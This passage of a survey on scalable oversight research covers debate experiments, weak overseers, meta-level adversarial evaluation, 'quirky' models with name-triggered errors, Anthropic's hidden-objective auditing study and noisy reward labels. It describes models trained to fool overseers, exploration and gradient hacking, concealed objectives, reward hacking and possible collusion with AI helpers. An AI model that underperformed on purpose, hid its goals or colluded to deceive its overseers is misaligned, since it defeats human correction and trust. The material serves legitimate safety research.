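Here p⊤ is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after hearing the case for it, and p⊥ is the probability that it assigns to the false answer after hearing the case for that answer. If p⊤ is 0.8 and p⊥ is 0.6, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so an honest model scores slightly higher than a lying one. The credulous judge assigns a probability of 1 in both runs, so its ASD is 0. A similar difference would be negative for the grader that forgets to carry, because it rewards the wrong method more than the right one.

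They tested the measure on 100 primary-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They reported results using a squared-error score instead of logarithms, which makes the best possible ASD 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge scored 1.24 when it decided alone and 1.23 when it read one side's argument. In consultancy, where it could also ask questions, it scored 0.28 to 0.37. They conclude that interaction with the stronger model made the judge easier to manipulate.

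This demonstration used one judge model, and it assumes that models following an instruction to argue for a false answer behave like models that intend to deceive. Taking a resource away from a judge causes errors only if the task requires that resource, and the missing calculator probably mattered little here. The researchers had prompted a model to write false solutions containing conceptual mistakes instead of arithmetic slips, because they thought debaters with calculators would rarely make such slips. Most of the judge's errors must have come from its being a weaker model.

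### Finding a model that is weak at the task

Experimenters who use a weaker model as the overseer have to check that it really is weaker at the task. Recchia and colleagues built five datasets that help with this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. The datasets contain worked solutions or arguments, some sound and some flawed, and experts recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed ones. The researchers then tested how well five models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, could judge the solutions.

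A sandwiching experiment without people needs a model that does badly at a task to serve as the overseer, a better but still imperfect model for it to supervise, and a standard that exceeds both. Recchia and colleagues found several suitable combinations of task and dataset. On a number of them, Llama 3.3 70B came last, and at least one other model scored clearly above it but below the human experts or the best model. The ranking varied by subject. For example, o3-mini was among the best at judging programs and medical answers but did poorly at identifying errors in legal arguments, so it could stand in for a weak overseer of legal work but not of programming.

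The ranking also depended on the task. GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling whether a solution to a graduate-level science question was flawed, but fell well behind them at identifying the error. An experiment that recorded only verdicts would make GPT-4o look like a reliable overseer on those questions, even though it rejected some solutions for the wrong reason.

A standard more accurate than both models was sometimes harder to find than a weak overseer. On the medical dataset, a single clinician judged only 57.7% of the solutions correctly, and almost every model did better. Lojban was the only dataset on which all of the models fell well short of a human expert. Recchia and colleagues reply that the other datasets still have expert-checked labels, so they can be used to test whether a protocol helps a weak judge supervise a model of middling ability. They acknowledge,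 however, that many of the flaws are partly artificial. A model often inserted them on request and experts then revised them, so they may differ from the flaws that a model trying to deceive would produce.

### Debate with borrowed errors

Elasky and colleagues used borrowed errors to test debate in May 2026. Their tasks were 976 competition programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which a solver has to produce an exact grid. The stronger model of each pair proposed an answer, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. They compared three main conditions:

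- **Answer only.** The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer.
- **Consultancy.** The proposer also argued for its answer.
- **Debate.** A critic, running on the same model as the proposer, said whether it agreed with the answer, and both then made their case.

Debaters and consultants defended only answers they had chosen themselves. Kenton and colleagues tested one version of consultancy in which the consultant chose its answer and another in which the answer was assigned. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table shows how many problems each model could solve by itself and how much higher the judge scored with debate than with consultancy.

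| Stronger model / judge | Task | Solved alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |

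The two small changes are within the range of chance. Qwen3-4B's solve rate was 13 points below its stronger partner's, and the two larger Qwen models were only 8.5 points apart, yet debate helped only the larger pair, so the small changes are not explained by the judge being too strong. The pairs differed in how well the critic and the judge could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Where debate failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge was when it saw only the answer, so the critic could add little.

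The judges in those two pairs also checked answers less often. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge verified the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. In the three successful pairs, the critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single independent critique would do as well with less computation.

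They then changed the judge for the largest Qwen model's programming answers. One change was to use a second copy of the 122B model as the judge. Another was to keep the 35B judge and delete instructions from its prompt, such as a warning to treat the proposer's defence as biased. The macro-F1 scores, as percentages, were:

| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge |
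|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
| Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |

Debate scored about the same every time while the other two conditions improved, so its advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7 with the simpler prompt and to 3 with the stronger judge. The measured benefit of a protocol therefore depends heavily on how poor the judge is without it. The improvement with the simpler prompt also shows that some of the 35B judge's errors came from the researchers' original instructions, which had caused them unintentionally, rather than from limited ability.

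The models also made different kinds of errors. When they saw only the answer, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemini 3 Flash approved too many wrong answers, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many right ones. Adding the critic's opening statement made Opus 4.5 accept 33.3 percentage points more of the right answers, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. This is compatible with the fall in false positives described earlier, which is relative to consultancy. Opus 4.5 would have been a poor choice for an experimenter who wanted an overseer prone to false positives, but only measuring its errors would have revealed this.

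Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so they present their explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis. In the two pairs where they found no gain, they can't rule out one of up to about 3 to 5 points. They also didn't train a model on the judges' verdicts, so the study measures how accurate those labels are, but not what a model would learn from them.

### How far a small model resembles a person

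Small models make different mistakes from people, and Burns and colleagues listed two ways this difference could make their results too optimistic. The first is that future models may find it easy to copy a human supervisor's errors, because they learn from human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The large models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so their low rate of copying the small models' errors may not carry over to human supervisors.

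The other concerns what the learner already knows. The large models' pretraining data probably included questions like those in the benchmarks, along with people's answers, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge that people had already shown in that data. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared in any text, and might be harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues reply that they meant to remove only one major difference between earlier experiments and the real problem, and that researchers can test the rest one at a time. They began to address the second problem with an experiment in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a newer model pretrained on unlabelled images. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet. For the first problem, they suggested a check with people, such as having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models.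 Until someone settles these questions, the failures deserve more weight than the successes, because the set-up may make the learner's task too easy. If it does, a PGR of 10% on reward modelling is a serious warning, while 80% on language benchmarks is weaker reassurance.

Even if a weak supervisor were perfectly realistic, the experimenter couldn't adjust its errors. Swapping in a larger model changes their rate, direction and pattern all at once, as it did when Elasky and colleagues replaced their 35B judge, so the experimenter can't tell which change affected the result. Burns and colleagues did not settle how different kinds of bias in weak labels affect the learner, but they made a first attempt at an answer with synthetic labels, whose errors they could set.

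## Adversarial behaviour placed inside the model

Experimenters who write errors into an overseer, or take them from a smaller model, study an overseer that nobody intends to use. Developers also need to know what their actual overseer would miss. To find out, they could leave that overseer unchanged and train a model to produce outputs that the overseer approves but that they know by other means to be bad. If the training succeeds, they have found a kind of bad output that the overseer misses.

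This approach was proposed under the name meta-level adversarial evaluation. It looks for models that make an oversight process fail, whereas ordinary adversarial testing looks for inputs that make a model fail.

### Local adequacy and proxy failures

The evaluation tests whether an oversight process is locally adequate, meaning that it can identify which of one model's actions in one use would have harmful consequences, in cases where the model itself knows. The proposers would test each use separately, because people who can judge a model's writing advice may be unable to judge its programming. One reader thought the method relied on similarities between weaker and stronger models. One of the proposers replied that it doesn't, because developers would run the test on the same model they plan to deploy.

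The experimenters do have to extrapolate in another way. They can't directly observe the failure that worries them, because their overseer can't see it. They need a proxy failure that they can observe and that is as hard for the model to get past the overseer as the real one. Ideally, the model would get away with the proxy failure if and only if it would get away with the real one.

Suppose that developers want a model to advise mathematicians in a new subfield, and fear that the mathematicians couldn't recognise deliberately bad advice. Nobody knows the subfield better than these mathematicians, so the developers could run the experiment in number theory instead. They would recruit overseers who know about as much number theory as the mathematicians know about the new subfield, and use number theorists as the reference overseer. They would then train the model to give advice that the non-specialists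 rate highly and the number theorists rate badly.

The overseer has to give the bad advice normal marks. The proposers suggest that the adversarial model's average reward from the overseer should exceed the tenth percentile of what ordinary training achieves, and that none of its outputs should score much lower than the worst output from ordinary training. Suppose the non-specialists mark advice out of ten, and nine in ten ordinarily trained models average above 6.5. An adversarial model that averages 7 from the non-specialists and 2 from the number theorists shows that the non-specialists can't be relied on. If every model that averages 2 from the number theorists averages only 4 from the non-specialists, the non-specialists are noticing the bad advice.

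### How experimenters know that an approved answer is bad

The number theory example gets its ground truth from people who know more than the overseer. Developers can get ground truth more simply by spending more per output to check a sample than they could afford to spend on every output in training, for instance by judging the sample themselves. A proxy failure is then any output that passes routine oversight but looks very bad on closer inspection. This method is easy to set up, but it can't reveal errors that the routine and careful checks both make.

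Experimenters can study forecasting with past events, a method known as backtesting. If the model's job is to predict how a political situation will develop over the next two months, they pick a similar situation from history and give the overseer only what people knew before some cutoff date. Because the experimenters know what happened next, they can train the model to make wrong predictions that convince the overseer. However, the model may have learned the outcome from its training data, which would give it an advantage over the overseer that it wouldn't have in a real forecast.

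When there is no better judge and no recorded outcome, experimenters can train two copies of the model to give contradictory answers that the overseer approves. If this works, at least one copy must be giving bad answers, even if nobody can tell which. Failing to produce such a pair proves much less, because the overseer may be forcing every model into the same mistake. For example, the grader that doesn't carry accepts only 75 for 47 + 38, so two copies trained for its approval would both answer 75. The proposers therefore want to combine this test with others that have a ground truth.

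The number theory version resembles sandwiching, except that in sandwiching the learner trains only on the overseer's reward. Quite different behaviours may earn about the same reward, and the experiment shows only the one the learner happened to adopt. A misaligned model could even behave well wherever it knew its developers could check, and badly elsewhere. Adversarial training removes this choice by pushing the model towards the worst behaviour the overseer will still approve. The proposers still recommend using both methods, because some improvements make a learner more honest without improving the overseer's judgement, and only sandwiching would detect them.

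### When a failed attempt is evidence of good oversight

The overseer fails the test if the adversarial training succeeds. If the training fails, either the overseer catches bad outputs or the training wasn't good enough to find the ones the overseer misses. The proposers argue that a failed attempt demonstrates local adequacy if two conditions hold.

First, the proxy failures have to represent the real ones. Number theory must be about as hard for the stand-in overseers as the new subfield is for the real ones. The experimenters also need a fairly accurate idea of how a model might try to deceive them, or they will build proxies for the wrong failures. The proposers think it is much easier to come up with a deception than to carry it out, so people might be able to anticipate models somewhat smarter than themselves. They expect this to stop working eventually. They are also more confident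 about spotting egregiously bad actions than answers that are merely less helpful than they could have been.

The other condition, which the proposers call capability elicitation, is that training must bring the model to as high a reward as it could reach if it were trying. A misaligned model might underperform on purpose so that its developers never find and fix the weakness. It could do this by never trying the behaviour that would earn the reward, which leaves training with nothing to reinforce (exploration hacking), or by influencing how training changes it (gradient hacking). Both were theoretical possibilities that nobody had observed when the proposers wrote.

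They suggest guarding against gradient hacking by testing models on easier tasks that involve understanding their own internals, such as predicting how training on a given example would change them. They expect a model to become good at these tasks before it can hack gradients. To counter exploration hacking, they would mix reinforcement learning with training to imitate people, so that a model could hold back only when it was very confident about which kind of training it was in. They have no remedy for cases where the reward is extremely sparse. For example, if a model is rewarded only for one exact phrase and has reason to withhold it, training can't reinforce the phrase because the model never produces it.

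The second condition is harder to verify, because the result is the same whether a model can't fool the overseer or won't try. A failed attempt by a model with no sign of these abilities is therefore good evidence, but that evidence weakens as models improve, which is when developers would most want to rely on it.

### Overseers that rely on AI help

The test covers the whole oversight procedure, including any people who examine the model's actions and any AI systems that assist them, but not the reward model that developers fit to the overseer's judgements. The proposers expect that if developers keep updating the reward model during training, the learner will gain little by exploiting its flaws. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) disagrees. According to that essay, a model is more likely to exploit an AI helper if the helper directly provides the training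 signal or if the model is aware of its situation, and less likely to if the model's training goal is largely independent of the helper's output. By that standard, a critic whose comments sway the overseer's marks is more likely to be exploited than a tool that only inspects the model's internals.

To evaluate a single learner, experimenters can run ordinary training many times, find the reward that 99% of runs exceed, and challenge a red team (people playing the adversary) to produce a bad model that exceeds that reward with no more training resources. Adding AI helpers creates an unsolved problem, because they might collude with the learner to make bad actions look good. Experimenters would then have to test all of the models together.

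With several models, there is no single reward to beat. The proposers tried replacing it with an approximate equilibrium, a set of models in which none could gain much by changing its behaviour alone. The red team would then look for a bad set that is also close to equilibrium. But if one model trains while the rest stay fixed, it will probably learn to produce inputs that fool them, which would mean the set was never in equilibrium. It is also unclear what an equilibrium means when models share weights or have limited computation.

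Every formal version the proposers devised had a counterexample. They considered the counterexamples fairly unrealistic and suggested that people could use common sense to judge whether a red team had exposed a real problem. That may work in obvious cases, but it offers no firm test for protocols such as critique and debate.

One of the proposers later regretted that nobody had really developed the arguments further, and wrote that there still wasn't much empirical research on the topic. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* reports one of the experiments that train a learner with an adversarial incentive.

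### Quirky language models

Researchers have also trained known faults into models to test methods for detecting or working around them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied whether one can read the right answer from a model's internal activity when its output is wrong. A model that imitates its overseer's errors might still represent the truth internally, and an overseer who could read that representation would no longer depend on the model's output.

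Mallen and colleagues needed models that gave a wrong answer despite having learned the right one. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true result, so for 47 + 38 the model should accept 85 in Alice's prompts but 95 in Bob's. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". Annotators are known to have left that shortcut in the original data, so a model could plausibly learn this error. The team made 12 such datasets and fine-tuned eight base models on each one separately, producing 96 quirky models.

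This method moves the rule-based error from the overseer into the learner. The experimenters know the right answer to every question, the wrong answer the rule gives, and which prompts trigger the rule. The model's answers to Alice's prompts show whether it could have answered correctly.

They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activity of one layer of the network, on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guesswork. Probes trained to follow Bob's labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes with correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe in the transfer test scored 0.79, closing 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change from easy to hard questions, the figure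 was 89%. A separate detector trained only on Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to say. Later researchers have tried other ways to read a model's knowledge. Some train a separate decoder to interpret the model's activity, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model.

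### Anthropic's hidden-objective model

Bob's error is a habit with a known trigger. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to give a model a goal instead. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew users wouldn't want that.

They began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, or marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The installation then had three steps:

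1. They continued the model's pretraining on AI-written documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, which presented the 52 errors as established facts. This taught the model about the errors without rewarding it for exploiting them.
2. They fine-tuned it on example answers that exploited 47 of the errors, and removed any example where one of the other five could have applied.
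3. They applied reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really had the 47 errors and was indifferent to the other five.

One of the 47 was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might have shaped the model's behaviour. Together with training against hostile questioning, this taught the model to conceal its objective.

Training never rewarded the model for exploiting the five held-out errors, so they test whether it learned something more general than 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues measured how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance, and the rate for the held-out errors also rose substantially during the later training. They then gave the model news articles, one of which reported a new error, such as reward models liking needless code blocks. When asked about a different article, the model sometimes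 included a needless code block. It followed such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than when it attributed them to mathematicians or academic reviewers. Models that had not been trained on the documents exploited the errors much less, so the behaviour depended on what the model had learned from the documents.

The experimenters knew the objective and the full list of behaviours, so they could grade anyone who tried to discover them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to attribute a given odd behaviour to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the errors.

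| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data, without one interpretability tool | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found after more than 70 |

The fourth team found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The differences among the first three mean little, since only four teams took part and they varied in size and background.

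### How far an installed fault resembles one that arises by itself

A fault that researchers install may differ from one that training produces by itself. This difference matters little for meta-level adversarial evaluation, because if a model gets bad answers past the overseer, the overseer can miss such answers, whatever led the model to give them. The difference matters more for quirky models and the hidden-objective model, because researchers use them to predict how well a detection method would work on a fault that nobody installed.

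The audit provides direct evidence that the difference matters. All three successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the documents that had installed the objective, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining data they received. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real objective might never appear explicitly in any training data. Their documents were also unusually easy to spot because they sat next to one another in the files and reused the same invented names, one of which led the third team to them. The first team's success with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first seemed. The researchers later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same query and no access to the model, would also have worked.

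The set-up also made the task harder in some ways. The model had been specifically trained in secrecy, which a naturally misaligned model might not be, and the team without access to the training data failed. The experiment therefore can't show whether a real audit would be easier or harder, but it does show that reading the training data helps a great deal when the data contain a description of the fault.

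Other researchers have removed this artefact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data or its prompt. Methods that used only the model's answers and methods that examined its internals both recovered the word. In a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the same group trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One, for example, answered as if it knew that the user was a woman. The most effective technique in every setting was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue. This technique had also helped two of the teams in Anthropic's audit. Auditors can therefore succeed without a document to find, though these secrets were small and the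 researchers had still installed them on purpose.

For quirky models, the method of installing the behaviour affected the results. Mallen and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that changes a model only slightly. When they adjusted all of the weights instead, the best probe closed 69% of the gap rather than 76%. Varying the question wording had a larger effect. On Mistral 7B, the average share of the gap closed across probing methods fell from 63% to 41%, and one method fell from 67% to zero. Putting the varied questions into a standard frame restored the average to 61%. On two of the datasets, the models had barely learned Bob's errors. On the capital cities dataset, probes trained on his labels scored 0.89 against a ceiling of 0.93, which left too small a gap to measure recovery.

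Mallen and colleagues also doubt that their main finding extends to every natural case. Their fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's existing circuitry, and little else needed the same space as the new knowledge. A real model could hardly store a separate record of every person's beliefs that can be read in any context. It might also have no separate honest and dishonest modes, and instead use a single process that matches the truth wherever people can check and departs from it only where they can't. The truthful examples used to train a probe would then come from the same faulty process. They suggest building quirky models with more natural training, such as preference feedback, and without a name in the prompt to mark the bad answers.

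The hidden objective may be more realistic than the way Anthropic installed it. Researchers at Redwood Research report that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because it raises their score. Marks and colleagues had to teach their model a similar goal with invented studies. If a model learned that goal from ordinary training, auditors would have no such studies to find.

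## Whether the pattern of errors matters more than their rate

Experimenters tend to summarise an overseer's errors in one number, such as 10% of labels flipped or 90% accuracy, however they produce those errors. One number would be enough if any two overseers with the same error rate trained equally good learners. Simple algebra gives the conditions under which to expect this, and several experiments have tested what happens when those conditions aren't met.

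### Why random errors average out

On a pass-or-fail task, let r be the true reward, 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. Suppose the overseer accepts a bad output with probability a (the false positive rate) and rejects a good one with probability b (the false negative rate), and nothing else about the output affects the verdict. A good output then earns 1 − b on average, and a bad one earns a. One formula covers both:

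average observed reward = (1 − b)r + a(1 − r) = a + (1 − a − b)r

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this is 0.2 + 0.7r, so good outputs earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2. A learner that is right 60% of the time earns 0.62, and one that is right 80% of the time earns 0.76, so the errors shrink the gap between them from 0.20 to 0.14. In general, the errors multiply every gap by 1 − a − b, so the ranking stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1. The grader that mismarked a random tenth of its additions is the case a = b = 0.1, and B-Pref's Mistake teacher does the same to comparisons.

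This condition is easy to meet. An overseer that accepts 60% of bad outputs and rejects 30% of good ones (a = 0.6, b = 0.3) still gives good ones a slightly higher average reward, 0.7 against 0.6. However, the number of judgements needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size. A learner needs about twice as many judgements as it would from a perfect overseer when a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and about a hundred times as many when a = 0.6 and b = 0.3. This helps to explain why random flips did so much damage in B-Pref and AlpacaFarm, where judgements were limited.

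Now suppose the false positive rate, a, depends on the output. One bad answer in sixteen cites an invented source, and the overseer accepts 95% of those but only 15% of other bad answers. The average rate is still (15 × 0.15 + 0.95) / 16 = 0.2.

| Kind of answer | True reward | Average observed reward, constant a | Average observed reward, a depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
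| Bad, ordinary | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Bad, with an invented source | 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The two overseers have identical error rates when measured before training, but the second rewards an invented source more than a good answer. To keep good outputs ranked above bad ones, the false positive rate on any kind of bad output plus the false negative rate on any kind of good output must be below 1. Error rates averaged over all outputs can't establish whether an overseer meets this condition.

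Some training methods use estimated error rates to correct the reward. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that these methods assume independent errors with known rates, whereas real labelling errors depend on the question and are hard to predict. They tested one such correction and four other refinements to the standard algorithm on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong answer keys. All five did about as well as the unmodified algorithm, and more than 3% worse on the MATH-500 benchmark than training on clean data.

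### Matched error rates, different results

In a 2023 study, Burns and colleagues trained large models on labels from smaller ones. In an appendix, they held the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. For their first test, they extracted the numbers (features) that a mid-sized model used internally to represent each question in a science dataset. The weak supervisor was a simple classifier that used only the first k features. The learner was the same kind of classifier but had more features, so it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly by ignoring the extra ones. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 questions for the learner.

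The learner did little better than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The learner trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The learner ended up close to that supervisor's accuracy before the flips, which means it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

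They also made six sets of labels for each of several language benchmarks, all with the weak model's error rate. One set contained the weak model's real mistakes. To make the others, they flipped the true labels of:

- questions chosen at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the ceiling model, trained on true labels, was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

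The performance gap recovered (PGR) differed greatly among the six, and so did how quickly the learners went wrong. A learner trained on the weak model's real mistakes often improved for a while before it started copying them. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, it started copying the errors much sooner, presumably because length is an easy cue. When labels were flipped at random, the learner often kept improving throughout.

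In the last experiment of the appendix, Burns and colleagues kept the weak model's labels but made them trivial to predict by adding a sentence to every prompt, which gave the weak model's verdict and asked what the learner thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra training term that rewards confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although that method still recovered some of the performance gap on several tasks.

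This last test changed only how easily the learner could predict its supervisor's labels, leaving the error rate and the set of wrong labels the same. The test is extreme, since a real overseer's verdict doesn't appear in the question. But it suggests that whether an error is systematic depends partly on the learner, because one model may easily detect a pattern that another can't. Burns and colleagues also warned that researchers can easily choose errors that a learner will overcome, such as random flips, but that these are very unlike the human errors that matter.

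An earlier comparison at nearly equal error rates had the opposite result. In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. To produce errors that depend on the image, they trained a neural network to 90% accuracy and used its predictions as labels. To produce random errors, they kept each true label with 90% probability and otherwise drew one of the ten classes at random. These labels were right about 91% of the time because the draw could return the original class.

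Their learner first picked up visual features from the weak labels and then trained on n true labels. If its error falls in proportion to 1/n^γ, a larger γ means that the error falls faster as true labels are added. Without weak labels, γ was about 0.45. When the number of weak labels grew with the square of n, γ rose to 0.97 with the network's labels and 0.81 with the randomly corrupted ones. Doubling the number of true labels therefore cut the error by about 49% with the network's labels and 43% with the randomly corrupted ones, compared with 27% without weak labels.

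Both kinds of weak label helped, and the image-dependent errors did no extra harm. Labels from a network that mistakes some cats for dogs probably still help the learner recognize which photographs look alike, and the true labels can then correct the category names. The learners in the 2023 experiments had no true labels. A systematic error is therefore more dangerous when the flawed overseer is the only source of supervision, the situation scalable oversight research is meant to prepare for.

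### Wrong answers that the learner already gives

In all of these comparisons, the learner trained on a fixed set of labels. In reinforcement learning, the learner is rewarded for its own outputs, so a wrong label can mislead it only if it produces an output that the label marks as correct. Mathematics training offers a clean test. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the learner's final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program is the overseer, and experimenters can make it err by changing the answer key.

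Even if they choose the problems at random, the errors are not random in the sense of the formula above. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, the overseer rejects every right answer to that problem and always accepts one particular wrong answer.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the true answer in the key with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. They trained open models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts.

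With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most learners did nearly as well as with clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong, but Llama in those two subjects, and Qwen on graph puzzles, got worse once half were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics was almost the same at every level of corruption, so it learned the wrong answers about as readily as the right ones, and the reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

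A learner's own favourite mistake makes a harsher key than a random number because of how the training algorithm works. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. For example, a learner might answer one problem eight times, giving the right answer four times, the same wrong answer three times, and a different wrong answer once:

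| Advantage of each answer | True key | Key is the common wrong answer | Key is a number the learner never gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (4 times) | +1.00 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Common wrong answer (3 times) | −1.00 | +1.29 | 0 |
| Other wrong answer (once) | −1.00 | −0.77 | 0 |

If the key is the common wrong answer, training pushes the learner away from the right answer and towards its existing mistake. If the key is an answer the learner never gives, all eight of its answers get no reward, so none has an advantage and the learner learns nothing from the problem. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the first kind of wrong key active and the second inactive.

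Inactive keys still lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 800 problems and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. It scored 24.8% before training, 44.5% after training with 10% inactive keys, and 36.1% with 50%. The team couldn't prepare active keys in advance, because whether a key is active depends on what the model currently answers, so they took wrong answers from the model as it trained. *DE-Venus* (2026) compared both kinds of key on the same model and found active ones harder to cope with. When 90% of the keys were active and wrong, accuracy fell sharply, and Yang and colleagues' correction method recovered only a little of it.

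That method replaces a key with the learner's most common answer, provided that the answer's share has been rising and that it has usually been the most common one before. It works because, early in training, accuracy rises on the problems with wrong keys almost as fast as on the others. What the learner picks up from correctly marked problems carries over. Yang and colleagues derive how large a share of wrong keys this effect can withstand:

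critical share = κGc / (κGc + Gn)

Here Gc and Gn are the average strengths of the push from correctly and wrongly marked problems, and κ measures how much progress on correctly marked problems carries over to wrongly marked ones. With equal pushes, the limit is one half when κ is 1 and one third when κ is 0.5. If every wrong key is inactive, Gn is zero and the limit rises to 1. No single error rate is therefore safe for every learner, though the result assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong one in the key.

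Changing the learner supports the same conclusion. Rahman and colleagues attribute Llama's failures to reasoning that did not support its final answers, which suggests that it was memorising them. They further pretrained a small Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The resulting model improved even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version did not. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning without the further pretraining made no meaningful difference in this test, and further pretraining followed by fine-tuning on bare solutions brought only modest gains.

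Zhu and Kang's results suggest that random wrong answers are not always milder. They trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on problems whose answer keys were all wrong. When the keys were wrong answers that a model had generated, it scored 8.5% to 10% below the same model trained on clean keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When the keys were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, it scored 6.7% to 27.8% below its own score before training.

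One possible reason is that a random number sometimes matches an answer the learner gives, so it isn't always inactive. A single accepted answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.9, so a few coincidences could dominate training when nothing else earns a reward. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using keys that the model was very unlikely to produce. This experiment also had no clean problems to correct the learner, because every key was wrong. It therefore doesn't refute the distinction between active and inactive keys, but it shows that "random wrong answers" is too loose a description of an overseer's errors.

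### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

An inactive key wastes a problem without misleading the learner. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and argue that some errors have almost no effect and that others speed learning up. They analyse policy gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of an output y, the score from which the learner computes the output's probability, grows at the rate

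π(y) × [R(y) − V]

where π(y) is the output's current probability, R(y) is the reward that the overseer gives it, and V is the average reward that the learner currently earns. An error in R(y) makes little difference if the learner almost never produces y. It also usually does no harm if the mistaken reward is below V, since the output would lose probability anyway (unless y is actually the best output). Shang and colleagues call these errors benign.

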